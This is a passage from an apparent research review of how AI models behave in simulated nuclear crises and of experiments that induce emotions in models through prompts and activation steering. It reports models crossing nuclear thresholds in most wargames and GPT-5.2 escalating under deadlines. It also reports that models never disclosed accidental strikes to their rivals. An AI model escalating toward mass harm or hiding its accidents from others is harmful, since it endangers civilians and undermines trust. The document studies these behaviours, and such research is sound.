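| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (about 7% of choices). Even when losing badly, models did no more than reduce the level of violence.

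The share of games with an actual nuclear strike could be somewhat lower than 95%. Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more as tactical use, including two strategic threats, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. Payne reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Nuclear actions also look less common when counted by decision instead of by game. One of Payne's tables lists 28 turns on which a model chose an action of 450 or more and the game continued, which is roughly 4% of the models' 650 or so choices. The table leaves out final turns, when some of the largest strikes took place, but even if every final choice was nuclear, the share would be about 11%. A long game gives each side many chances to cross a threshold, and one crossing is enough for the game to count.

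In Payne's game, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. A match between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, even though each rated the other's threats as highly credible. Credible threats did deter the challenger in the island game, perhaps because it had more to lose than the players in Payne's game.

### Accidents that the program added

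Some of the escalation came from Payne's simulation itself. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. These accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games (86%). Press reports that describe these accidents as miscalculations by the models are wrong, because the program injected them at random.

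Only the affected model learned that its move was an accident. The instructions suggested that it consider telling its rival, but no model disclosed an accident, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. An accident could therefore lead the models to choose further escalation.

Accidents also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and multiple tactical strikes (725) in another, and the program raised both choices to strategic nuclear war (1000). Gemini was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war, by the fourth turn of a game in which it was briefed to strike first.

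### What the rules and the briefing rewarded

On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. The models couldn't see the numerical scores, but they saw the territorial balance and the history of both sides' moves, so they could work out that escalating gained territory. A concession would usually have lost them territory. The models may therefore have left the eight options unused because they understood the game, and a person playing to win would have done the same.

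Nuclear war carried only a small penalty in this game. If both sides used tactical weapons, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces per turn, and the scoring did not count civilian deaths. For a leader who rates the harm of backing down at 2, reducing the harm of nuclear war from 100 to 4 raises the highest chance of war the leader should accept from 2% to 50%, even if the leader is just as fearful as before.

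The briefings also encourage escalation. In one scenario, a permit to mine rare minerals goes to whichever side holds more territory after 15 turns, and the loser gets nothing. In another, the opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack, the side that strikes first will probably survive, and hesitating means annihilation. In a third, the leader is told that losing means the end of the government and that "all options must be considered". None of the briefings describes what a nuclear strike would do to civilians.

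Claude twice cited a line from its instructions, "this opportunity may not come again", as a reason to press its advantage. The line does not appear in the prompts Payne printed, but the rising state's power-transition briefings do describe this as its moment to challenge the established order.

Such briefings would also sway a calm, calculating human, because an almost certain attack is well above the 40% chance at which striking first made sense in the surprise-attack example. But not all the models did what the briefing suggested. Claude opened the first-strike scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, because its intelligence reports had "significant gaps" and acting on them might cause the war it wanted to prevent.

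The agents' profiles also assigned them temperaments, and gave one leader a high tolerance for risk. Each side received an intelligence report describing the other leader as dangerous under pressure or prone to dramatic escalation. The models used this material. For example, Gemini justified a nuclear demonstration by writing that its reputation as "Premier Beta" rested on refusing to be intimidated.

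Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the profiles don't explain the differences between models. It doesn't show how far the models would have escalated without a profile, because every game included one. Older models may have been less sensitive to such descriptions. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing all the members of a simulated team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the actions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose.

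### Deadlines

The largest change in Payne's results was in GPT-5.2, which escalated much further when games had a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder rose from 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of the open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline.

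A simple calculation can explain this change, whereas a lack of fear can't by itself, because GPT-5.2 presumably had no more fear in the open-ended games. Suppose a nuclear strike gains a player 3 points now, and the rival's retaliation takes away 5 on the next turn. The strike is worth −2 if another turn follows, but 3 on the last turn, when the rival can no longer retaliate. GPT-5.2 reasoned in much this way at the end of the contest over minerals. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a tactical strike and won.

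A desperate person could also write that sentence, but we can't tell from the words alone whether anything like desperation exists inside the model.

The games with deadlines also had different storylines. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the country or its government with destruction. Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. In the contest over minerals, which had a deadline but no threat to the country's survival, GPT-5.2 still crossed the nuclear threshold. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds, when the program did not enforce the deadline.

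### Safety training and Cold War texts

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Raters tend to prefer diplomatic answers to violent ones, so the model may learn to avoid escalation even when a game rewards it. The deadline games suggest that the model can lose this restraint under pressure. Even then, GPT-5.2 said it would strike only military targets and avoid population centres, and it never chose the top rung.

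Payne can't prove this without access to OpenAI's training data. Rivera and colleagues' results give it some support, because their untrained model chose nuclear strikes more than 30 times as often as any of the trained ones. But some of those strikes may have come from confusion, since the untrained model was worse at following instructions and the researchers left out its record of past actions to fit the prompt into its limited memory.

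If safety training is the cause, a model can learn some restraint without anyone giving it fear. GPT-4-Base was trained on human writing, which contains many descriptions of frightened people, but this did not make it cautious.

The training text could also encourage escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. The Cold War writing that Payne points to would fit one pattern in the games. Models readily crossed the tactical nuclear threshold but almost never chose all-out nuclear war, and a planner in the 1950s might have drawn the line in the same place. Neither study tested whether the training text has this effect, which would require training two otherwise identical models, one with this literature and one without it.

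### Nuclear decisions without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent, a score or a deadline. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each of those 76, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

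Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues think this is consistent with the nuclear taboo, but warn that advice that suggests nuclear threats so readily could help make them seem normal.

In the same scenario, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real policies, since a quarter of the answers that the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The models' choices changed with the name of the country, although their capacity for fear stayed the same.

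Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly increased nuclear threats and strikes in three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 in GPT-5.2 and 4.1 in GLM-4.7. These effects are small compared with GPT-5.2's jump in Payne's deadline games, so a frightening briefing is unlikely to explain that jump unless it interacts with a deadline, an opponent or a score.

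The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In Payne's tournament, each pair of models played a given scenario only once or a few times, so a second tournament could have produced different winners and a different number of nuclear wars.

### The same decision in Japanese

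*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presents the model with a much more one-sided decision. Two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. After nine rounds, the model chooses its move for the tenth and last. A nuclear launch eliminates the opponent and wins the game immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expect the model to win. The prompt contains no mention of civilians or ethics.

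Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. The model's side was losing badly, level with its opponent, or so far ahead that it would win without a launch. These are the launch rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
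| Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Far ahead | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Japanese also reduced launches by the two other Claude models, and by Gemini Pro 3.1 when its side was far ahead (from 53% to 13%). The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Other languages sometimes increased launches. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every French and Portuguese run when its side was far ahead.

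Because a poor translation could have changed the prompt, Touchent also gave Sonnet the English prompt and varied only the language in which it had to reason. When Sonnet was far ahead, it launched in 93% of runs if it reasoned in English and 37% if it reasoned in Japanese. The instruction to write out all its analysis in English had no emotional content, yet adding it raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

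Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese referred to moral duty and millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. Its English answers sometimes did the same. Sonnet was far ahead in 30 of the English runs. It launched in one of the 13 where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers, and the model produced its reasons and its decision together, so the words may not have caused the restraint.

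Touchent suggests that the memory of the atomic bombings is built into everyday Japanese. A single prefix, *hibaku*, marks survivors, pianos, trams and trees as having been through the bombing. If so, a model might pick up from text some of the dread that Payne thinks people got partly from images of Hiroshima. But the word "Hiroshima" in Japanese script appears only once in 8,646 answers, and in one situation French reduced Sonnet's launches to zero without any such vocabulary. In French, Sonnet usually argued that a launch would be excessive. In both languages, the models' answers sound more like moral judgement than fear.

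GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so it shows how much the setting matters:

| Setting | What a nuclear strike could bring | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues' questions | No score and no winner | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's game without a deadline | Territory, with retaliation likely | 17% of games |
| Payne's game with a deadline | A last chance to avoid defeat | 100% of games |
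| Touchent's final move, in English | Certain victory with no retaliation | 100% of answers |

A percentage of games isn't comparable to a percentage of answers, but that difference alone can't explain such a wide range. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons most when a strike brought victory and carried little or no penalty in the game. A lack of fear may have allowed the model to follow these incentives so closely, but the incentives determined whether it launched.

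### Does a lack of fear explain the rest?

The models' own words give some support to the first of Payne's two readings of the weak taboo, a lack of fear. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn it threatened to destroy its opponent's cities. This resembles the behavior of some of Bechara's patients, who knew which decks were bad and kept choosing from them. But the game rewarded Claude's threat, whereas the bad decks cost the patients money.

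Payne's other reading is that people may be less restrained than they seem. No great-power crisis has ended in nuclear use, but there have been few serious ones, and we can only study those that ended without it. If there have been ten crises that each had a 10% chance of going nuclear, the chance that all ten would pass without nuclear use is 0.9^10, or 35%. If each had a 26% chance, that figure would still be about 5%. The record therefore can't rule out a taboo that fails fairly often. A 95% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the record, but few real leaders have faced anything like Payne's scenarios, which have a fixed final turn and a prize for whoever escalates further.

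Tong Zhao's doubt about whether models understand the stakes is hard to test in a game. Touchent told the models that they were in an academic simulation, so a model that treated a launch as a move in a game would have been right about its situation. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still launched occasional nuclear strikes, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-5.2's efforts to spare cities suggest that it gave civilian deaths some weight, at least in Payne's game.

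None of the studies by Payne, Touchent, or Jensen and colleagues included a group of people playing the same nuclear game. Human players would also know that nobody was going to die, and some might well use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. Most of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey approved of a nuclear strike, even though they could feel fear and other emotions. If human experts used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's deadline games, there would be little difference between them and the models for a lack of fear to explain. If the experts used them in one game out of ten, the difference would be real, but it could still be due to values, experience or understanding of the stakes.

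None of these experiments varied a model's level of fear while keeping the game, the briefing and the model the same. Researchers can do this by adding fear or anger to the prompt or to the model's internal activity, then running the same crisis again, which is easier with a language model than with a president.

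## What happens when an emotion is induced in a language model

To test whether anger makes a model escalate, researchers have to induce something like anger in it and keep everything else the same. Mikhail Mozikov and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024, using strategic games and ethical dilemmas. Like most researchers at the time, they induced emotion through the prompt. Others have since asked models to imagine emotional scenes or altered the models' internal activity. Each method raises a different doubt about what the researchers have changed.

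### Labels, imagined scenes and steering

The simplest way to induce an emotion in a language model is to name the emotion in the prompt. This works with any commercial model, but the model may treat the label as an instruction to role-play. If the prompt also describes how an angry agent behaves, the model may only be following that description.

Ho and colleagues instead asked each model to describe a scene that would provoke the emotion, without naming it. They left the scene in the conversation as something the model had said about itself, and then started the game. Because the scene doesn't name the emotion, any change in play can't be a response to the word "angry", but the model may still be playing the character of the angry person it described.

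Ho and colleagues checked that the method worked by having the models rate the emotion on valence and arousal. Most models rated anger as unpleasant and high in arousal, as people do. Two of the six gave anger and sadness overlapping ratings, so they excluded those two models from the main experiment. A correct rating is weak evidence that the method worked, though, because a model can recognise anger in a text without the anger affecting its decisions.

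Researchers can use activation steering to show that a direction in a model's internal activity affects the model's choices. To show that the emotion is responsible, they also have to check that the direction represents the intended emotion and that an equally strong push in a random direction does not have the same effect.

### How to build an anger vector

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du et al., 2026) built steering vectors from 241 short descriptions of events that caused anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. Volunteers had written the descriptions, and other people had largely agreed on the emotion. The researchers rewrote them in a uniform style so that the vectors would capture emotion rather than writing style.

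A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers record that list at the end of each description. They average the lists for the angry texts, average the lists for all the others, and subtract:

anger difference = average activity on angry texts − average activity on other texts

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Two angry texts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (3, 2). Two other texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 1), so the angry texts raise both numbers, the first more than the second.

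The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the one direction that accounts for most of the variation in a set of lists. Ideally this keeps what the angry texts have in common and drops accidents of topic. In the toy example, the resulting vector would point the same way as (2, 1) and have a length of 1, which makes it about (0.89, 0.45). The researchers add it while the model runs:

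new activity = old activity + α × anger vector

The strength of the push is α. If the old activity is (1, 1) and α is 1.5, the new activity is about (2.34, 1.67). Lin and colleagues applied the push in the middle third of the layers, throughout the text, at four strengths from 0.6 to 1.5.

The principal component step can fail if researchers first centre the angry texts on their own average, because it then finds the direction in which those texts differ most from each other. In the toy example, that direction is (1, −1), which has little to do with anger. The published description refers to "mean-centered" differences, but doesn't make clear whether Lin and colleagues centred the texts this way.

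They also tested whether steering changed the emotion that a model reported. They steered one layer at a time in three small Qwen2.5 models, with 88 layers in total, and asked the model to pick its current emotion from seven labels. At a strength of 1, the anger vector made "anger" the most likely answer at 20 of the 88 layers, while the fear vector made "fear" the most likely answer at none. Even at a strength of 40, the fear vector did so at seven layers at most. Steering many layers at once, as in the games, may work at a lower strength. Still, the test gives little reason to believe that the fear vector induces fear, the emotion Payne suspects models lack.

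### Angry buyers walk away

The largest effects come from the simplest method. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, had pairs of agents negotiate the price of 350 real products, from groceries to houses. Each buyer and seller was neutral or had one of five emotions. The prompt named the emotion, told the agent to show it throughout, and gave a short instruction for it. These are the average results from five models for four kinds of buyer:

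| Buyer | Deals | Rejections | No result by the last turn | Average discount when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% |

All the deal rates look low because half the buyers had a budget below the seller's minimum price, so agents that followed their instructions could reach a deal in at most 50% of cases. Neutral buyers made roughly 30% of the possible deals, happy buyers nearly 60%, and angry buyers less than 1%.

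The instruction for anger was to respond firmly and resist aggressive requests for discounts, which could itself make an agent stubborn. Luca and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, giving agents only the name of the emotion. Even then, angry buyers reached a deal less than 2% of the time with every type of seller.

Anger seemed to put pressure on the sellers. They lowered their prices about twice as fast per turn for angry buyers as for neutral ones, much as people offered more to Reed and DeScioli's angry actress. Part of this difference may be due to the shortness of negotiations with angry buyers, since sellers may make their biggest cuts early. But the angry buyers almost never accepted the better offers. A leader who behaved this way might frighten a rival into offering to withdraw, but still go to war.

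Angry sellers behaved less predictably. They lowered their prices faster than any other sellers, despite instructions to be firm, and made about half as many deals as neutral sellers. The buyer's emotion affected deals more than the seller's did, perhaps because the buyer had the final say on whether to accept.

### Anger in the gambling task

Ho and colleagues found much weaker effects when they induced emotions with imagined scenes and had models play the Iowa Gambling Task. They tested four models in three kinds of agent. The simplest had only the history of its choices and results, another also wrote out its reasoning, and the third kept notes on its strategy. On average, happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety had no significant effect on the score, although emotion had affected people's scores in an earlier experiment.

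Anger changed how one model responded to losses. When GPT-oss-20b kept notes and chose mostly bad decks in the first 20 rounds, the angry version moved towards the good decks less than the neutral version did over the next 20 rounds. This resembles the difficulty changing course that Fellows and Farah saw in patients with brain damage. The pattern was significant only in GPT-oss-20b, though it appeared weakly in one other model.

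Anger also affected how widely the simplest agents explored. When angry, two Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds, by about 0.85 standard deviations, and Qwen2.5-7B settled into repeating one deck about 11 rounds earlier. GPT-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 explored more when angry, by 0.33 and 0.56 standard deviations, but these differences were less certain. None of these changes reliably improved or worsened later choices.

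With 12 combinations of model and agent, some differences would appear by chance, but the early repetition in Qwen2.5-7B is unlikely to be one of them. Its probability under chance alone was 0.0003, or about 0.004 after multiplying by 12 to correct for the 12 comparisons.

The results may differ from those of the negotiations partly because an angry agent has nobody to punish in a card game. The scene used to induce the anger also had nothing to do with the game. In a crisis, a leader would usually be angry at the rival, so the negotiations may be the better guide to how anger would affect the leader's decisions.

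### The dollar auction

Lin and colleagues used seven types of game, including one specifically about escalation, the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

Suppose the bids for a dollar stand at 60 and 50 cents. The lower bidder loses 50 cents by stopping, but gains 30 cents by bidding 70 if the rival then gives up. The same reasoning applies when bids exceed the value of the prize. At bids of $1.00 and 90 cents, the lower bidder loses 90 cents by stopping, but only 10 cents by bidding $1.10 if the rival then gives up. Each step makes sense on its own, but both players can end up paying more than a dollar.

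The researchers turned 3,261 situations into versions of this game. Some came from records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory, and some from StarCraft II, a war video game. The rest were invented workplace dilemmas. In each, the model had to choose whether to persist or stop.

They measured the effect of an emotion in two ways. Drift is how far choices move from the neutral choice in either direction, as a share of the possible range. Aligned drift counts only movement in the direction expected of people:

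drift = average of |emotional choice − neutral choice| ÷ range

aligned drift = average of direction × (emotional choice − neutral choice) ÷ range

The direction is +1 if people feeling that emotion tend to do more of a behavior, −1 if they tend to do less, and 0 if there is no clear tendency. In the dollar auction, it is +1 for anger, −1 for fear and 0 for the other four emotions.

Suppose a model plays four auctions, where 0 means stopping and 1 means persisting. Its neutral choices are 0, 0, 1, 1, and its angry choices are 1, 0, 0, 1. Two of the four choices changed, so the drift is 0.5. One change was towards persisting and the other towards stopping, so the aligned drift is (1 + 0 − 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0. Anger changed half the model's choices without making it more persistent overall.

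The actual results were similar. Among 23 models that answered without written reasoning, drift in the dollar auction ranged from 0.057 to 0.416, while aligned drift ranged only from −0.010 to 0.022. The model with the most drift, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had an aligned drift of −0.005.

The scoring partly explains the low aligned drift. If the published figures average all six emotions equally, the four with a direction of 0 limit aligned drift to about a third of total drift. Even with that limit, Qwen2.5-0.5B could have reached about 0.14. The weak fear vector may have lowered its result further.

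How each emotion should be expected to change people's behavior is also uncertain. Where direct evidence was thin, Lin and colleagues relied on Lerner and Keltner's theory of fear and anger, which Lu and colleagues could only partly replicate. A model that doesn't persist more when anger is induced may therefore be less different from people than its score suggests.

Models matched the expected direction better when they responded to offers in the ultimatum game, with an aligned drift of up to 0.381. But the researchers expected most emotions, including anger, fear, disgust and sadness, to make people reject more offers. So a vector that made a model reject more offers for almost any reason would have scored well.

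### A push in any direction

Lin and colleagues also steered the models with random vectors. When the models wrote out their reasoning, random vectors changed choices slightly more on average than emotion vectors did in all 23 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, drift was 0.291 with random vectors and 0.283 with emotion vectors. The size of the drift is therefore weak evidence for an effect of emotion, because steering with no emotional meaning also changes these small models' choices.

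The emotion vectors moved some models' behavior slightly closer to people's in some games. Across all the games, average aligned drift reached 0.074 with emotion vectors but stayed between −0.005 and 0.008 with random ones. There was almost no sign of this effect in the dollar auction.

The results for random vectors also need replication. In every model that wrote out its reasoning, random and emotional drift differed by 0.005 to 0.008, even though total drift varied threefold across these models. Independent random vectors would normally produce less consistent differences.

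Written reasoning often made the models less stable. With emotion vectors, 18 of the 23 models drifted further when they reasoned before answering. In the dollar auction, Zamba2-2.7B's drift rose from 0.057 to 0.397. Lin and colleagues suggest that later reasoning steps reinforce a small early bias. In a family of models trained to reason at length, longer reasoning was associated with more changed choices and more emotional words, although longer texts contain more words of every kind.

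But 19 of the 23 models also drifted further with random vectors when they reasoned, so longer reasoning seems to amplify disturbances in general. Having a model reconsider suspicious reasoning reduced drift only a little. Asking a model to think carefully before it recommends a strike might not protect it from emotional material in its briefing.

### Valence, arousal and control

A second steering study got a different result from its random control. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along scales of valence, arousal and dominance. Dominance is a sense of being in control, and it helps to separate anger from fear.

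The researchers first trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a longer list in which most entries are zero and the rest are easier to interpret. They then gave the model the same task with different emotional labels, found which entries changed most, and used those entries to steer the model.

Steering with randomly chosen entries changed performance on a logic test about 71% less than steering with the emotional entries did. The emotional entries therefore had a specific effect on this test, whereas the size of the drift in Lin and colleagues' games was not specific to emotion. The studies used different models, methods and tasks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

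Agents steered towards high dominance revised their plans about 38% less often than those steered towards low dominance. Revising less often could help an agent that already has a good plan, but in a crisis, a government whose plan is failing needs to notice and change it.

Sun and colleagues found that inducing moderately unpleasant valence in a model cut its rate of harmful, biased or false output by 53% compared with neutral. High dominance cut the rate by 68% on average, partly because the model more often replied only that it could not answer. These settings worked best of several the researchers tried, so some of the improvement is probably luck. They tested the model's answers to questions and requests, not its decisions against an opponent.

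### Angry words and forgiving words

Talks with an angry tone do not always break down. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 disputes between people with 250 simulated by each of four models. In each dispute, a buyer and a seller argued over a sports jersey bought for a sick nephew, with a refund, a bad review and apologies at stake. The researchers gave the models personalities but did not induce an emotion.

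All four models expressed more anger than people did, according to a program that scored their messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed the most (0.65, compared with 0.29 for people) but almost never walked away from a dispute, while Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed much less anger than Claude and walked away from 53% of its disputes.

A model's words and choices can even move in opposite directions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness, which are traits rather than emotions, in Qwen2.5-7B. When the model decided how much of $100 to give away, steering with the altruism vector worked as intended, raising the average gift from $15 to as much as $55.

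Forgiveness steering made the model sound more forgiving, but in several games it made less forgiving choices. After a betrayal, for example, the steered model wrote about rebuilding trust in careful steps and sent a small amount, around $30. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player and consider what it could gain by investing more. Another language model rated how forgiving each response was and gave the careful answers high scores.

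Subtracting the altruism vector did not reliably make the model selfish, and subtracting it strongly sometimes made the model more generous. If emotion vectors behave the same way, subtracting an anger vector may not make an agent calm, and subtracting a fear vector may not make it fearless. Researchers who want to compare a model with and without an emotion would have to check that both versions behave as intended.

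### When the opponent shows the emotion

A model can also respond to emotions that its opponent displays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted player with a virtual face. A cooperative-looking player showed regret after exploiting the model, while a competitive-looking one showed joy, much as in de Melo's earlier experiment with people. The models saw only pictures of the faces, with no description.

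The faces influenced Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which do not reason at length before answering. In an analysis that also included earlier data from people, average cooperation was 54.6% with cooperative-looking players and 43.6% with competitive-looking ones. The faces had no significant overall effect on the newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which do reason at length. These newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds when the opponent's strategy was generous and in 18% when it was exploitative.

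The newer models could still read the faces and mentioned them when explaining their choices. Gemini 3 responded to them somewhat, especially when a player with a bad reputation behaved generously. de Melo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give emotion less weight when the opponent's actions are more informative. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, including their training data and safety training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

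If this holds in a crisis, a leader who displays fury without moving any forces may have little influence on a newer model. A leader who shows regret after an accidental strike may have just as little influence, which would make de-escalation harder.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2's choices more than faces did. In the last round, when generous players could no longer respond, GPT-5.2 always defected against them, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated. GPT-5.2 also escalated most when Payne's game had a final turn, which supports the explanation that it calculates what it can do without retaliation.

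### Playing an angry character or weighing risks differently

An agent may strike because it is imitating an angry character in a story, or because its emotional state has changed how bad it considers each outcome. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing the agent's decisions across different levels of risk, but not by looking at a single decision.

In the surprise-attack example, it made sense for a calm country to strike first once the chance of an enemy attack passed 40%. Three agents might respond as follows to a briefing that states the chance of an enemy attack:

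| Chance of attack | Calm agent | Agent that counts being struck as twice as bad | Agent playing a furious leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Waits | Waits | Strikes |
| 30% | Waits | Strikes | Strikes |
| 50% | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |

The second agent still responds to the risk but strikes when it is lower, while the third ignores it. Fear could also change an agent's beliefs, so that an agent that reads "30%" acts as if the chance were 50%. Researchers could detect this by asking the agent for its own estimate. Sun and Zhang found that a model's generosity and its expectation of generosity from others correspond to partly separate vectors, so an emotion might change one without the other.

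Luca and colleagues' angry buyers look most like the furious leader, because they rejected almost every offer, even as sellers cut their prices. Ho and colleagues' angry GPT-oss-20b responded less to losses, which is closer to a change in how the agent weighs risks, though a stubborn character would play the same way. Steering doesn't rule out role-play either. It involves no instruction to play a part, but a vector built from stories of angry people may make a model continue as one of them.

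How to restrain an agent depends on how the induced emotion affects it. If the emotion changes how the agent weighs losses, better evidence that no attack is coming can still dissuade it from striking. An agent that is acting out fury may strike regardless of the evidence, but might stop as soon as someone changes its role.

### From simple games to a military crisis

None of these experiments induces an emotion in a model during a military crisis that lasts several turns, so any conclusion about escalation depends on whether results from simpler games also apply to such crises. Abdurahman and colleagues' virtual town comes closer, because its agents felt threatened for three simulated days, but they had no armies or escalation ladder.

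These results may not carry over to international crises. The models in Lin and colleagues' main comparison are far smaller than those that played Payne's nuclear game, and emotion may sway them more easily. The stakes are also lower for a buyer, who goes without a product after walking away, than for a leader, who may start a war by rejecting the last offer. In most of these experiments, the researchers set the emotion at the start and kept it the same, whereas a leader's anger would grow or fade with the rival's moves.

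Assigning a language model a character that greatly changes how it negotiates a price may have no effect on how it plays a wargame. Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated pacifists and sociopaths chose much the same military actions.

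## Emotion representations that language models learn in training

The experiments on induced emotion compared models that researchers had made angry or fearful with neutral models, to which they had added no emotion. A neutral model may still have learned something from human writing that works like fear or desperation, and an alarming briefing could activate it. If so, the models in Payne's nuclear games were not emotionless, and a "lack of fear" would mean that any fear-like activity was too weak to change their choices.

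### Why predicting text would teach a model about emotion

A model that keeps track of people's emotions can better predict what they will write next. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. By the same reasoning, models probably represent many other human states.

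Developers then train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and presumably they haven't specified how it should command a nuclear power in a crisis. Anthropic thinks the model fills such gaps with what it has learned about people, much as a method actor would.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this later training increased the activity of the representations for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced it for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Much of the earlier pattern remained. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) cites Anthropic's correlations between the model before and after this training, which were 0.83 for neutral scenarios and 0.67 for challenging ones. Anthropic measured both versions with vectors from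 the finished model, so the comparison assumes that this training did not change the vectors' directions.

### From 171 words to 171 vectors

Anthropic's researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels each emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. The model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and built a vector for each emotion from differences between averages of the model's activity, much as Lin and colleagues built their anger vector. They also removed the main directions in which the model's activity varied on unemotional dialogue, so that the vectors would reflect less of the grammar and subject matter.

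Similar emotions produced similar vectors. The vectors differed most along two directions, which corresponded roughly to valence and arousal and correlated with human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively. On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion.

Reading an emotion from a model's activity is weak evidence that the model does more than associate words. A story about a desperate man may never use the word "desperate", but it will mention things associated with desperation, such as his arrest or lost job. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried to identify 12 emotions in similar stories using only the average of fixed word vectors, which ignores context and word order. This method was right 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

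Another of Anthropic's tests is harder to explain this way. A user tells Claude how much Tylenol (paracetamol) they have taken and asks for advice, and only the dose changes between versions. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude answered, and the "calm" vector became less active. Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors can't be used to rerun this test, because the wording hardly changes.

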